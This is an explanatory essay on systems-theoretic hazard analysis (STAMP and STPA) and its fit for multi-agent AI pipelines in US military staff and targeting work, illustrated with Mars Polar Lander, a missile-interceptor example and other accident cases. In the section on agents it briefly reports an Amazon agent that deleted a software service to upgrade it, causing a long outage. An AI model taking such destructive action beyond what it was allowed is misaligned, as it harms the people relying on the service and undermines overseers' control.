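# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis for multi-agent military workflows

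## Hazards, losses and military work done by several AI agents

Hazard analysis is the branch of engineering concerned with finding ways a system could cause harm before it does. The system can be a machine or a combination of people and equipment, such as an aircraft with its crew, a hospital ward or a military headquarters. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis is a newer approach, developed mainly by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is based on the observation that interactions between a system's parts can cause harm even when each part works as designed.

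During 2026 the United States armed forces have been moving parts of their staff work (the reading, checking and drafting that supports a commander's decisions) to AI programs that can pass results to one another. It is unclear whether an approach designed for engineered systems can find the dangers in such work.

### Losses, hazards and failures

An analysis starts by identifying losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible for a system find unacceptable. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, counts death and injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure as losses. According to the Eclipse Foundation's glossary of the method, a loss should not name a part of the system or a cause. For example, an analyst should list civilian deaths as a loss without mentioning a software fault that could lead to them, because including the fault would settle on a cause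 before the analysis begins.

A hazard precedes a loss. Thomas defines it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A car stopped across a railway line is a hazard. The driver doesn't control when trains come, so a sensible analyst assumes one will. An approved strike on a building that civilians use is also a hazard, because the number of deaths depends on who is inside at the time, which the headquarters staff cannot choose. The distinction between hazards and losses is useful because the people who run a system can try to keep it out of hazardous states, but have little control over what happens around it.

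A component fails when it does not do what its specification says it should. Reliability concerns how seldom components fail, while safety concerns whether losses happen, and a system can have either one without the other.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for Leveson's method of hazard analysis, describes a case from Washington state, where car ferries link the coastal islands. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Drivers parked on the ferries and switched off their engines, and the devices disabled the cars when the ferries sailed. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device had worked as specified. Nobody was hurt, and the loss was one of transport, but a deck of immobile cars would be far more serious on a ferry that had caught fire. By contrast, a rental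 car whose starter motor fails every other morning in the company's own car park is unreliable but endangers nobody.

The same handbook describes a military case in which some Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. One pilot was told to target the plane ahead of him and launch a dummy missile as a test. Apparently nobody involved knew that the weapons software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so when the pilot carried out the test, the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed the test plan and the software had worked as designed, so an investigator would find no broken part.

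### How the older methods work

Analysts use the older methods to find parts whose failure could cause an accident. To draw a fault tree, an analyst puts the accident at the top, asks which events could directly cause it, and joins them with "and" if the accident needs all of them or "or" if it needs only one. The analyst then does the same for each event until every branch ends in the failure of a single part. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst starts with the parts, lists how each could fail, and works forward to the effect on the whole system. A variant considers only failures that could lead to a critical loss. In both methods, engineers can assign probabilities to the failures and combine them, then add spare parts, barriers or checklists where the result looks too high.

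Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. If two pumps each fail once in a hundred demands, and the accident needs both to fail, the analyst multiplies and gets one in ten thousand. If the pumps share a power supply, that figure may be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft's system for drawing smoke away from the cabin was supposed to be a barrier between a battery fault and the passengers, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

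Leveson and Thomas accept that the older methods suit simple electromechanical equipment, where parts behave much the same alone as they do together. They object that software and people do not fail at random as a valve does, so a failure rate for them has little meaning. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, adds that fault trees and failure modes analysis have changed very little while digital components have spread into almost everything that engineers build. She is arguing for her own alternative, which treats safety as a matter of controlling how the parts behave together, so her criticism needs some qualification. An analyst can write "software substitutes a live missile" into a fault tree, but has to think of it first, and asking how each part could fail gives little help in thinking of something that happens when no part fails.

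### Agents, orchestrators and pipelines

An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or instruct other agents. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can act on an instruction, for example by replying to emails, updating software, or compiling sources and drafting a report on them (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026).

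When a task is too large for one agent, an orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, divides it and assigns the parts. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes an orchestrator agent that produces the documents for military training exercises. In each round, the orchestrator interprets the current state of the job, then queries a helper agent, calls a ready-made function, or revises something it produced earlier. The result becomes the input to the next round. A written strategy sets out which helpers to query and when, because some parts of a scenario depend on others.

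An agent pipeline is a group of AI agents that each do part of a task and pass results to one another and to people. In a headquarters, the agents might divide the work much as human staff do. One agent reads incoming reports and extracts places, times and descriptions. Another matches each described place to map coordinates. A third checks the coordinates against lists, such as a register of hospitals and schools that forces must not strike. A fourth drafts options for the commander, and a fifth condenses them into a briefing for the officer who has to choose. Each later agent works mainly from the earlier agents' output.

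*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a coordinating agent that splits a request among specialised agents, each with a restricted set of tools and data. One of their jobs is to estimate the severity of a threat from radar detections, signal intercepts and intelligence reports, and to show the operator the chain of evidence along with the estimate. Splitting the work can also improve performance. *IFPV* (2026) divides planning among agents called Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator, and reports that its system improved mission success by 19.4% over a single language model that planned in one step.

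Splitting the work also means that a mistake in one step can affect later ones. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) warns that an inaccurate mission analysis, the early step in which planners establish the task and the situation, makes flawed options much more likely. It concludes that this step needs the highest precision of all. This is sound advice for making one part more reliable, but it does not apply when every part is already accurate.

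According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), armed forces also want agents because a language model can interpret a goal that an officer states in ordinary words, even if no programmer anticipated it. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for orchestrators that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

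### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

The most prominent American programme of this kind is Agent Network. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed it in a January strategy as the second of seven "pace-setting projects". Its stated scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department unveiled the project on 25 June 2026, and MeriTalk reported that human-supervised agents would support operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making.

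The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The technology comes from Palantir, which already provides the software beneath the military's main targeting platform, and Lumbra, a newer firm that makes software for orchestrating agents. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight but does not explain in the release how the agents will divide the work.

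It does state that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That describes who takes the final step, but agents that scan everything and present a few options still shape the choice, because a commander cannot weigh an option that was never presented or a doubt that was lost before the options arrived. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

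Palantir's existing platform, Maven Smart System, lets users select a target that image-recognition software has detected, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike, all on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The system also includes a tool for supplying AI assistants with an organisation's own information. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said that before Maven, people moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems. This was slow, but each transfer gave a person a chance to notice something odd about the detection.

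Stanley said in September 2026 that the department was extending Maven to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Far more people encounter agents through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025. The best official count of agents there is imprecise, with the CDAO (2026) saying on 23 June that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands" in the portal's first six months. An unnamed Pentagon official gave Breaking Defense more precise figures for mid-April, less than five weeks after Google's agent-building tool became available: over 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions. That averages about eleven sessions per agent, though use was very uneven. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated Defense One item sponsored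 by Google, puts the total at more than half a million agents. The number of users has also grown. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million at the start of September, in a workforce of 3 million, and later that month a senior official gave a figure of over 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These agents handle unclassified work. Some of the most popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, and a person is expected to review each draft before submitting it. Most seem to be single assistants, not pipelines. But if one officer's agent summarises reports and a second officer's agent drafts an estimate from the summary, the two officers have made a small pipeline that nobody designed. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*,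 a defence official who does not work on Agent Network said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. Other units are deliberately designing whole teams of agents. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported in October that an Army Cyber Command task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles including network analyst.

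Sceptics tend to cite agents that did something plainly wrong. Breaking Defense mentions Kiro, an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service in order to upgrade it, causing a 13-hour outage. Engineers can address such incidents with a permission check on deletions. In a different case, one agent might extract the right building from a report, a second might return the right coordinates, and a third might correctly find no entry for them on the list it was given. An officer might then approve an option that is lawful and sensible given the information in the briefing. Where could a hazard still come from if each agent and officer does the assigned part correctly?

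## Safety as a matter of control: the STAMP accident model

Leveson argues that accidents come from a lack of control, because nobody has made sure that the parts' combined behaviour stays within safe limits. She built this idea into a general model of why accidents happen, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An investigator who uses STAMP asks which limits the system broke, and why the people and equipment responsible for enforcing those limits did not do so. A broken part may be one reason.

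### The control loop and its flaws

A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard. Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor that must stay below a certain temperature. If engineers decide to cool it with a condenser, they need a further constraint that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software then controls the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. The limit on the whole plant has now become a rule for one program, and a programmer who saw only that rule could not tell what it was for.

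Each constraint needs a controller to enforce it. A controller is a person, organisation or program that gives control actions, which are commands, permissions or refusals that change what something else does. It needs feedback, which is information about the state of the process it controls, and a process model, which is what it takes to be true of that process. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller's covers every aircraft in the sector. Leveson takes from control theory four conditions for controlling a process: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to observe its state.

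Controllers usually have controllers above them. In a regulated industry, a legislature constrains a regulator, which constrains a company, whose managers constrain the operators of the equipment. Laws, budgets and work instructions go down, and audits and incident reports come up. This arrangement is called the control structure. It changes as people use it and often becomes less safe, a shift that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen called migration.

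Control can break down at any point in the loop. The controller may receive wrong instructions from the level above, or follow a procedure that no longer suits the process. The safety analysis for early implanted pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. That assumption no longer held when doctors later used the pacemakers in children.

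The process model may be wrong, which Leveson considers the most common source of accidents in which no part fails. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Its captain had sailed believing that the bow doors were closed. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them.

A controller may also give an unsafe control action, give a safe one at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or give none. Even a correct action may have no effect, because a valve jams, a subordinate ignores the order or a pump has no power. Outside disturbances can push the process into a state from which the controller cannot recover it.

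Finally, feedback may be absent, false or late. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, a valve indicator showed whether the valve had power, not whether it had moved. Late feedback is harder to prevent by design. A waterworks can measure residual chlorine quickly, but testing for bacteria, which is more accurate, takes longer, and people drink the water in the meantime. When several controllers share a process, their control actions can also conflict.

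Software that only advises a person is still part of the control loop. Leveson points out in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that such software must still contain a model of the process, because it controls the process indirectly. The person then needs a model of both the software and the process. An agent that drafts strike options exercises this kind of indirect control, even though an officer makes the decision.

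The list of flaws is least developed for human controllers. Leveson accepts that working conditions and values shape what they do, but says it is too early to classify these influences.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting, as planned, before it entered the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board concluded that the descent engines had almost certainly shut down too early. The lander sent no data on the way down, so the board could not rule out other causes.

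Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that gave a signal when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could briefly set off a sensor. JPL reported that these false signals lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds in tests of the legs. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings.

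The software stored the landing signal. About a minute later, when the radar measured 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The legs had stopped shaking by then, so every sensor passed. The software then enabled the engine shutdown and, because the landing signal was still stored, cut the engines at once. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000), who had chaired the review board, said the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, compared with 2.4 in a normal landing. Adding one line of code to clear the stored signal fixed the problem in the next lander's software.

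In STAMP's terms, the safety constraint was that the engines must run until the lander reached the surface. The software was the controller, the shutdown was its control action and the leg sensors supplied its feedback. The stored signal was part of the software's process model and was false from the moment the legs unfolded. Leveson stresses that the false signals were normal, expected behaviour for the legs, and that the software did what its requirements specified.

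A STAMP analyst would then go up the control structure to ask how the flaw got in and why nobody caught it. JPL found that much of the answer lay in how the engineers passed information to one another. A sentence in the requirements for the whole lander forbade any use of the sensor data above 12 metres, a figure that engineers later raised to 40. Whoever wrote the software specification carried over the neighbouring requirements but left that sentence out. The engineers had started reading the sensors well in advance as a precaution, to keep the computer's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused trouble on other missions.

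The team had several chances to notice the flaw. A leg test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signals. Two weeks later the team went through the code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but an error in a drawing had left the sensors wrongly wired, so the test did not reveal the flaw. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. The flaw became known only when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the software cut the thrust anyway.

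### Testing the argument from interactions

Leveson uses cases like this one to support a general argument, which runs as follows:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings.
2. Parts that all meet their specifications can combine into a hazardous state.
3. Therefore nobody can establish that a system is safe by checking its parts one by one.

To support the claim that safety belongs to the whole system, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but it is safe only in the desert. She also says that talk of a valve's safety is meaningless without knowing where the valve will go. Her argument requires only the weaker claim that an engineer cannot pass a part as safe for every use. An engineer can still reasonably call a battery dangerous if it catches fire in ordinary use, whatever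 someone plans to put it in. Safety is an ordinary property of a whole, which Leveson compares to the shape of an apple. The shape results from the apple's cells, although no single cell has it.

One true example is enough to show that parts that work correctly on their own can cause an accident together. The rental cars disabled on the Washington ferries are one example, and the live missile fired during a test is another. These examples do not show how common such accidents are. Leveson believes that in most accidents involving software, the software did exactly what its specification required. Establishing her claim would take far more evidence, but the argument does not depend on it.

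The conclusion does follow, with one qualification. Suppose a system has three parts, with specifications A, B and C. Checks on the parts can show that each part meets its own specification. To establish safety, someone must also show that A, B and C together rule out the hazard in the conditions the system will meet:

(A and B and C and the expected conditions) → no hazard.

No check on a single part can show this. If an engineer has shown it another way, perhaps by mathematical proof, then checking the parts is enough, but the engineer has then analysed the whole system, which is what Leveson asks for.

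Leveson accepts that studying parts separately works for many systems, provided that the parts do not act on one another through feedback, that each behaves the same alone as it does within the system, and that their interactions are simple enough to consider on their own. Many simple machines come close to meeting these conditions, but a group of agents does not if each one works from text that another has just written.

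Reliability still matters, though some systems can be safe without it. Leveson notes that in old railway signals, a weight pulled the arm to "stop" if the cable broke, so the signal was safe even when it failed. An aircraft over an ocean has no such safe state, so much of its safety depends on the reliability of its engines.

### Is a bad specification a failed component?

One could object that somebody always got a specification wrong in these accidents, and that a wrong specification is a failed component like any other. Mars Polar Lander fits this objection well. One document omitted a sentence that another contained, and a clerk comparing them line by line could have found the omission. Casani told Congress that the software "was not properly implemented". Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted an official report's finding of "inadequate software design and test". It is not unusual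 to call this a failure, since Del Frate (2012), in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, found that engineers often apply the word to events that do not fit their own traditional definition.

Leveson's reply depends on that definition, under which a part that meets its specification has not failed. The lander's software specification required a landing signal after two consecutive positive readings from a sensor that had passed its check. It set no limit on how old the readings could be, so the software met its specification. If "failure" also covers requirements that prove unwise, then every accident involves a failure by definition, and identifying one doesn't help an engineer decide where to look.

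The reply is right about the practical point. Redundancy would not have helped, because a second computer running the same software would have cut the engines at the same moment. To see that the specification was wrong, someone had to know how the legs behaved as they unfolded, and neither the software nor its specification contained that information. The missing sentence would not have supplied it either, because it did not mention false signals. JPL thought that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have assumed that the altitude rule already dealt with them.

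However, the objection does show that the distinction between the two kinds of accident depends on where the analyst sets a component's boundaries. Someone who treats the team that wrote the specification as a component, responsible for carrying over every requirement, can fairly say that the team failed. STAMP allows for this because it also treats the team as a controller in the control structure. The lander is therefore a mixed case. The ferry cars are a clearer example of Leveson's point, because nobody had dropped a requirement about ferries.

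The lander is also evidence that older methods can find such hazards. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft that September, JPL had more than 50 senior experts draw up a fault tree for the landing. According to JPL, the tree included premature triggering of the touchdown sensor. The experts set this hazard aside because the contractor's description of the software and its testing gave them no cause for concern. They had a false picture of the software, and an analyst using STAMP would have depended on the same description.

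### Chains of events

Most accident investigators work with a chain of events, in which each event leads directly to the next and the remedy is to break a link. Leveson objects that the choice of links is largely up to the investigator. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer instead selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the keystroke, including the pilot's haste, charts that did not match the computer's database, and the absence of an international standard for such data. All seven are plausible, and the chain model has no rule for choosing among them.

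The choice can lead to deaths. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and set out only to stop handlers from forcing it, although investigators had recommended changes to the aircraft itself. Less than two years later, a door opened on another DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed in the same way, and 346 people died.

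McDonnell Douglas arguably stopped its event chain too soon, and a longer one would have reached the design. STAMP's advantage is that it directs the investigator to each level of control in turn, including the designers and the regulator. Someone must still judge where the control structure ends.

### Swiss cheese

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the scene. Others are what Reason called latent failures, such as poor design or understaffing, which managers and designers may have introduced years earlier. Like Leveson, he wanted investigators to look beyond the person operating the system just before the accident.

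His picture fits part of the Mars Polar Lander story. The code review, the leg test and the fault tree were three slices, and the flaw passed through a hole in each. But the picture explains only how a danger gets past the defences, not how it arises. No slice represents the combination of a leg that shook as expected, a sensor that picked up the shaking and a program that stored the reading. The picture also doesn't explain why several holes might open together. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 killed at least 2,000 people, pressure to cut costs had weakened several defences. Managers had halved the maintenance and operating staff and switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable. Leveson thinks the Swiss cheese model is popular because it is easy to grasp, and that it oversimplifies causes for the same reason.

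### Perrow and whether such accidents can be prevented

The sociologist Charles Perrow came closer to Leveson's diagnosis than Reason did. *Normal Accidents* (1984) identifies two features of dangerous technologies: complexity, which means that parts interact in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see, and tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rare. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Leveson would agree, although she thinks an accident can begin without even a small failure.

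Perrow doubted that the nuclear industry could run its plants safely, and thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. A rival group studied what they called high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, and concluded that a well-run organisation can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, fault both schools for confusing reliability with safety. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also argue that the rival group's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

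Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because she thinks engineers partly choose how complex and tightly coupled their systems are. Her example is a door in front of a high-voltage outlet. A designer can run the circuit through the door, so that opening it cuts the power, or can use a sensor, a computer and a switch, which do the same job but can fail in many more ways. The designer could make the second design safer by adding a spare computer, but could also return to the first. She also devotes a chapter to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as an example of success with a dangerous and complicated machine.

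One good programme cannot refute Perrow, because he never said that accidents would be frequent. Leveson also concedes to him that engineers are now attempting systems too complex for them to manage intellectually, and that the surest protection against some hazards is not to build the system. She admits that designers often have good reasons to prefer a computer to a simple circuit, such as flexibility, lower weight or remote operation. A large part of the dispute is therefore about institutions. Leveson makes a strong case that engineers can design out many of these accidents, but Perrow doubted that organisations that profit from complexity would let them, and an accident model cannot settle whether he was right.

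## How STPA finds unsafe control actions, step by step

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for applying the STAMP model before an accident happens. The analyst looks for ways control over a system could break down, so that engineers can change the design. Leveson intended it to be used from the earliest stage of design, when changes are cheap, but analysts can also apply it to a finished system.

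The US Missile Defense Agency did this in the mid-2000s, when it was joining separately developed radars, ships, command centres and interceptors into one Ballistic Missile Defense System and needed to know how safe the combination was. Pereira, the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard, of the consultancy Safeware Engineering, describe the analysis in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (2006). They explain the method using the Fictional Missile Interceptor System, which destroys incoming missiles by colliding with them. Leveson says that the example differs from the real system for security reasons, but that its problems resemble some that the analysts found in the real one.

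STPA now has four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Leveson's 2011 book counts only the last two as steps and treats the first two as preparation, but the work is much the same.

### Defining losses and hazards

The analyst starts with what the people responsible for the system want to protect, then lists the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and a safety constraint for each hazard. The analyst also sets the system's boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. At a nuclear power plant, that includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it toward a city.

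In STPA, a hazard should name the whole system, the condition to avoid and the losses that could follow, as in "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". Like a loss, it should not name a cause, such as "brake failure". It should also avoid the word "unsafe", which does not specify the dangerous condition. A list of more than about ten hazards usually contains too much detail.

The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. A further constraint can cover violations, for example by requiring someone to detect them and prevent a collision.

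In the interceptor example, the hazard is an inadvertent interceptor launch. The system's specification already includes the matching constraint that such a launch must be improbable.

### Modelling the control structure

The second step uses the hazards and constraints, along with any design documents and operating manuals, to produce a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and their feedback.

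A command authority at the top of the interceptor system gives the operators doctrine, engagement criteria and training, and receives exercise results and readiness reports. The operators switch the fire control software between testing, exercises and live operations, and tell it when it may engage a target. Fire control uses radar data to plan an interception and sends instructions to a launch station. The launch station loads the interceptor's flight computer and runs the launch sequence. The flight computer arms the interceptor or makes it safe, and ignites the rocket motor. Each level sends status reports to the level above it.

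The diagram shows who can direct whom, not how the parts are wired together. Pereira and colleagues warn that an engineer cannot make one by copying message names from an interface specification, because much of a specification has no bearing on control. An arrow also doesn't mean that anyone will obey the command or that a report will be accurate.

If the design is unfinished, the analyst can work out what feedback it needs. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's brake computer, which has to pulse the brakes in a skid. Its process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is skidding, and determining that requires feedback on wheel speed. If a responsibility has no matching feedback, the analyst can spot the flaw at this stage.

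### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action in the diagram and asks how it could lead to one of the hazards. The result is a list of unsafe control actions. There are four types, which Pereira and colleagues illustrate with four different controllers:

- **Withheld.** The flight computer does not make the interceptor safe, because the launch station cuts its power before an abort has finished.
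- **Given.** The launch station arms a real interceptor when it should be dealing with a simulator.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The operators order "weapons hold" only after an interceptor has inadvertently launched.
- **Stopped too soon or kept up too long.** The command authority cuts back the training that keeps operators able to prevent an inadvertent launch.

The analyst confirms or rejects each of these possibilities, which range from a computer's power supply to a training programme. The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as braking or training.

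Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. They treat too much, too little and the wrong direction as varieties of "given". The analyst can still miss unsafe control actions, because they have to think of the situations in which each type would be dangerous.

A well-formed statement has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. For example:

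*The launch station* (controller) *gives* (type) *the arm command* (control action) *during a test while a live interceptor is connected* (context), *which can lead to an inadvertent launch* (hazard).

The context matters most, because designers would not have included the command to arm an interceptor if it were always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe two common mistakes. One is to replace the context with the outcome, as in "gives the arm command, resulting in a launch", which leaves engineers with no condition to guard against. The other is to write down what the controller believes, as in "when it takes the interceptor for a simulator". A false belief is only one possible cause of the unsafe action, and STPA identifies causes in its fourth step.

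The analyst records an unsafe control action even if the design already has a safeguard against it, because the safeguard might fail. The analyst then inverts the statement to get a constraint on the controller. For example, the launch station must not give the arm command during a test while a live interceptor is connected.

### Generating contexts with a table

An analyst who relies on imagination alone will miss some contexts. Leveson credits John Thomas, her co-author on the handbook, with devising a procedure in which the analyst considers every combination of the relevant conditions for each control action.

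A small example is the door in front of a high-voltage source, which Leveson used in her argument with Perrow. In the computerised version, a controller turns the power off when someone opens the door and on again when the door is closed. The hazard is that a person is exposed to the energy source. The controller's process model has two variables, the power (on, off or unknown) and the door (fully closed, at least partly open, or unknown), which give 3 × 3 = 9 contexts. The table shows the contexts in which withholding the "power off" command could lead to the hazard.

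| | Power on | Power off | Power unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Door fully closed** | No | No | No |
| **Door at least partly open** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Door position unknown** | Yes | No | Yes |

Four of the nine contexts are hazardous, and one statement covers them: the controller does not give "power off" when the door may be open and the power may be on. The bottom row is the easiest to forget, and Leveson points out that a constraint requiring the power to be off "when the door is open" would miss it. The handbook's rule is that a context should describe the real state and not a belief, but a door's real position is never "unknown". An analyst can reconcile the table with this rule by assuming the worst and counting the door as open whenever the controller does not know its position.

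The controller can give or withhold each of two commands, so the nine contexts lead to 36 questions before the analyst considers timing. A third variable with three values would raise the number of contexts to 27, and ten such variables in all would give 59,049. Filling in the table by hand is therefore practical only if the analyst first picks out the few variables that matter to the hazard, which takes judgement.

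### The "fire enable" command

Fire control sends a "fire enable" command to the launch station to allow live launches. Until the command arrives, the launch station discards any launch order and returns an error. Pereira and colleagues analyze the command for all four types of unsafe control action.

If fire control withholds "fire enable", no interceptor can launch. The analysts call this a possible mission concern rather than a hazard, because the hazard they are studying is an inadvertent launch. That classification depends on the losses listed in the first step. If they had listed the destruction of a defended city as a loss, they would have to mark the same omission as unsafe.

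If fire control gives the command incorrectly, the launch station starts accepting launch orders. This command alone won't cause a launch, but a second incorrect or mistimed command could then lead to one.

A late "fire enable" command only delays the launch sequence, but an early one opens a period in which an inadvertent launch is possible. The risk depends partly on how early the command comes. In the worst case, "fire enable" and "fire disable" arrive in the wrong order, and the launch station could stay ready to fire when everyone intends it to be off.

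The fourth type does not apply, because "fire enable" is a single command and has no duration.

"Incorrectly" is too vague by the standards of the handbook, which was written 12 years later. A context table makes it precise. Suppose the analyst chooses three yes-or-no variables: whether there is a threat, whether the operators intend to fire, and whether live interceptors are connected to the launch station. That gives eight contexts, four of which involve only simulators, so nothing can launch. Of the four with live interceptors, the one with both a threat and an intention to fire is the system's intended use. The other three are unsafe, and the most obviously dangerous is the one with neither a threat nor an intention to fire.

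### Identifying loss scenarios

The fourth step uses the unsafe control actions and a more detailed control structure that includes sensors and the equipment that carries out commands. From these, the analyst develops loss scenarios that explain why a controller would give an unsafe control action and how a safe one could fail to take effect. Engineers use the scenarios to change the design, write tests or add procedures. To cover enemy action, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst also ask at each point whether an adversary could insert, alter or block the information.

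Pereira and colleagues found two ways in which fire control could send "fire enable" when live interceptors were connected but there was no threat and no one intended to fire.

One concerns the meaning of an "active track", a radar track of something that might be an incoming missile. Fire control sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and at least one track is active. The specification didn't say what made a track active, so the analysts interviewed the developers and learned that the software could retire a track if the radar had seen nothing for a set period, the predicted time of impact had passed, or an interceptor had hit the target. Operators could switch off each rule, but nobody had considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three. Old tracks would then stay active forever, and an accidental "weapons free" would send "fire enable" at once, even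 if there was no threat.

The other arises during periodic tests of the system, in which operators use a simulator that imitates an interceptor's flight computer. An earlier hazard analysis had recognised that a test command might reach live equipment, so the designers made the launch station report whether any live interceptors were connected. If that changes, fire control warns the operator and offers to switch to the matching mode. However, the report takes a moment to arrive, and in that time fire control could send a "fire enable" meant for a test to a launch station with live interceptors.

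Every component in these scenarios works as intended. In the testing scenario, the danger comes from a gap that an earlier safety measure left. Leveson would fix the track problem by correcting the software's requirements. Warning operators never to switch off all three rules would be easier, but she thinks relying on people not to make mistakes is almost certain to lead to accidents.

### Thomas's procedure for building scenarios

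The third step uses fixed wording, while the fourth has traditionally depended more on the analyst's ingenuity. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) quotes a complaint that the scenario process "feels ad-hoc" by comparison. His newer procedure derives four classes of scenario from each unsafe control action, based on where around the control loop things go wrong. The table shows the classes for a command that a controller should not give.

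| Class | General form | Example with "fire enable" |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe controller behaviour** | The feedback is correct, but the controller gives the command anyway | The radar sees nothing, but fire control keeps an old track active |
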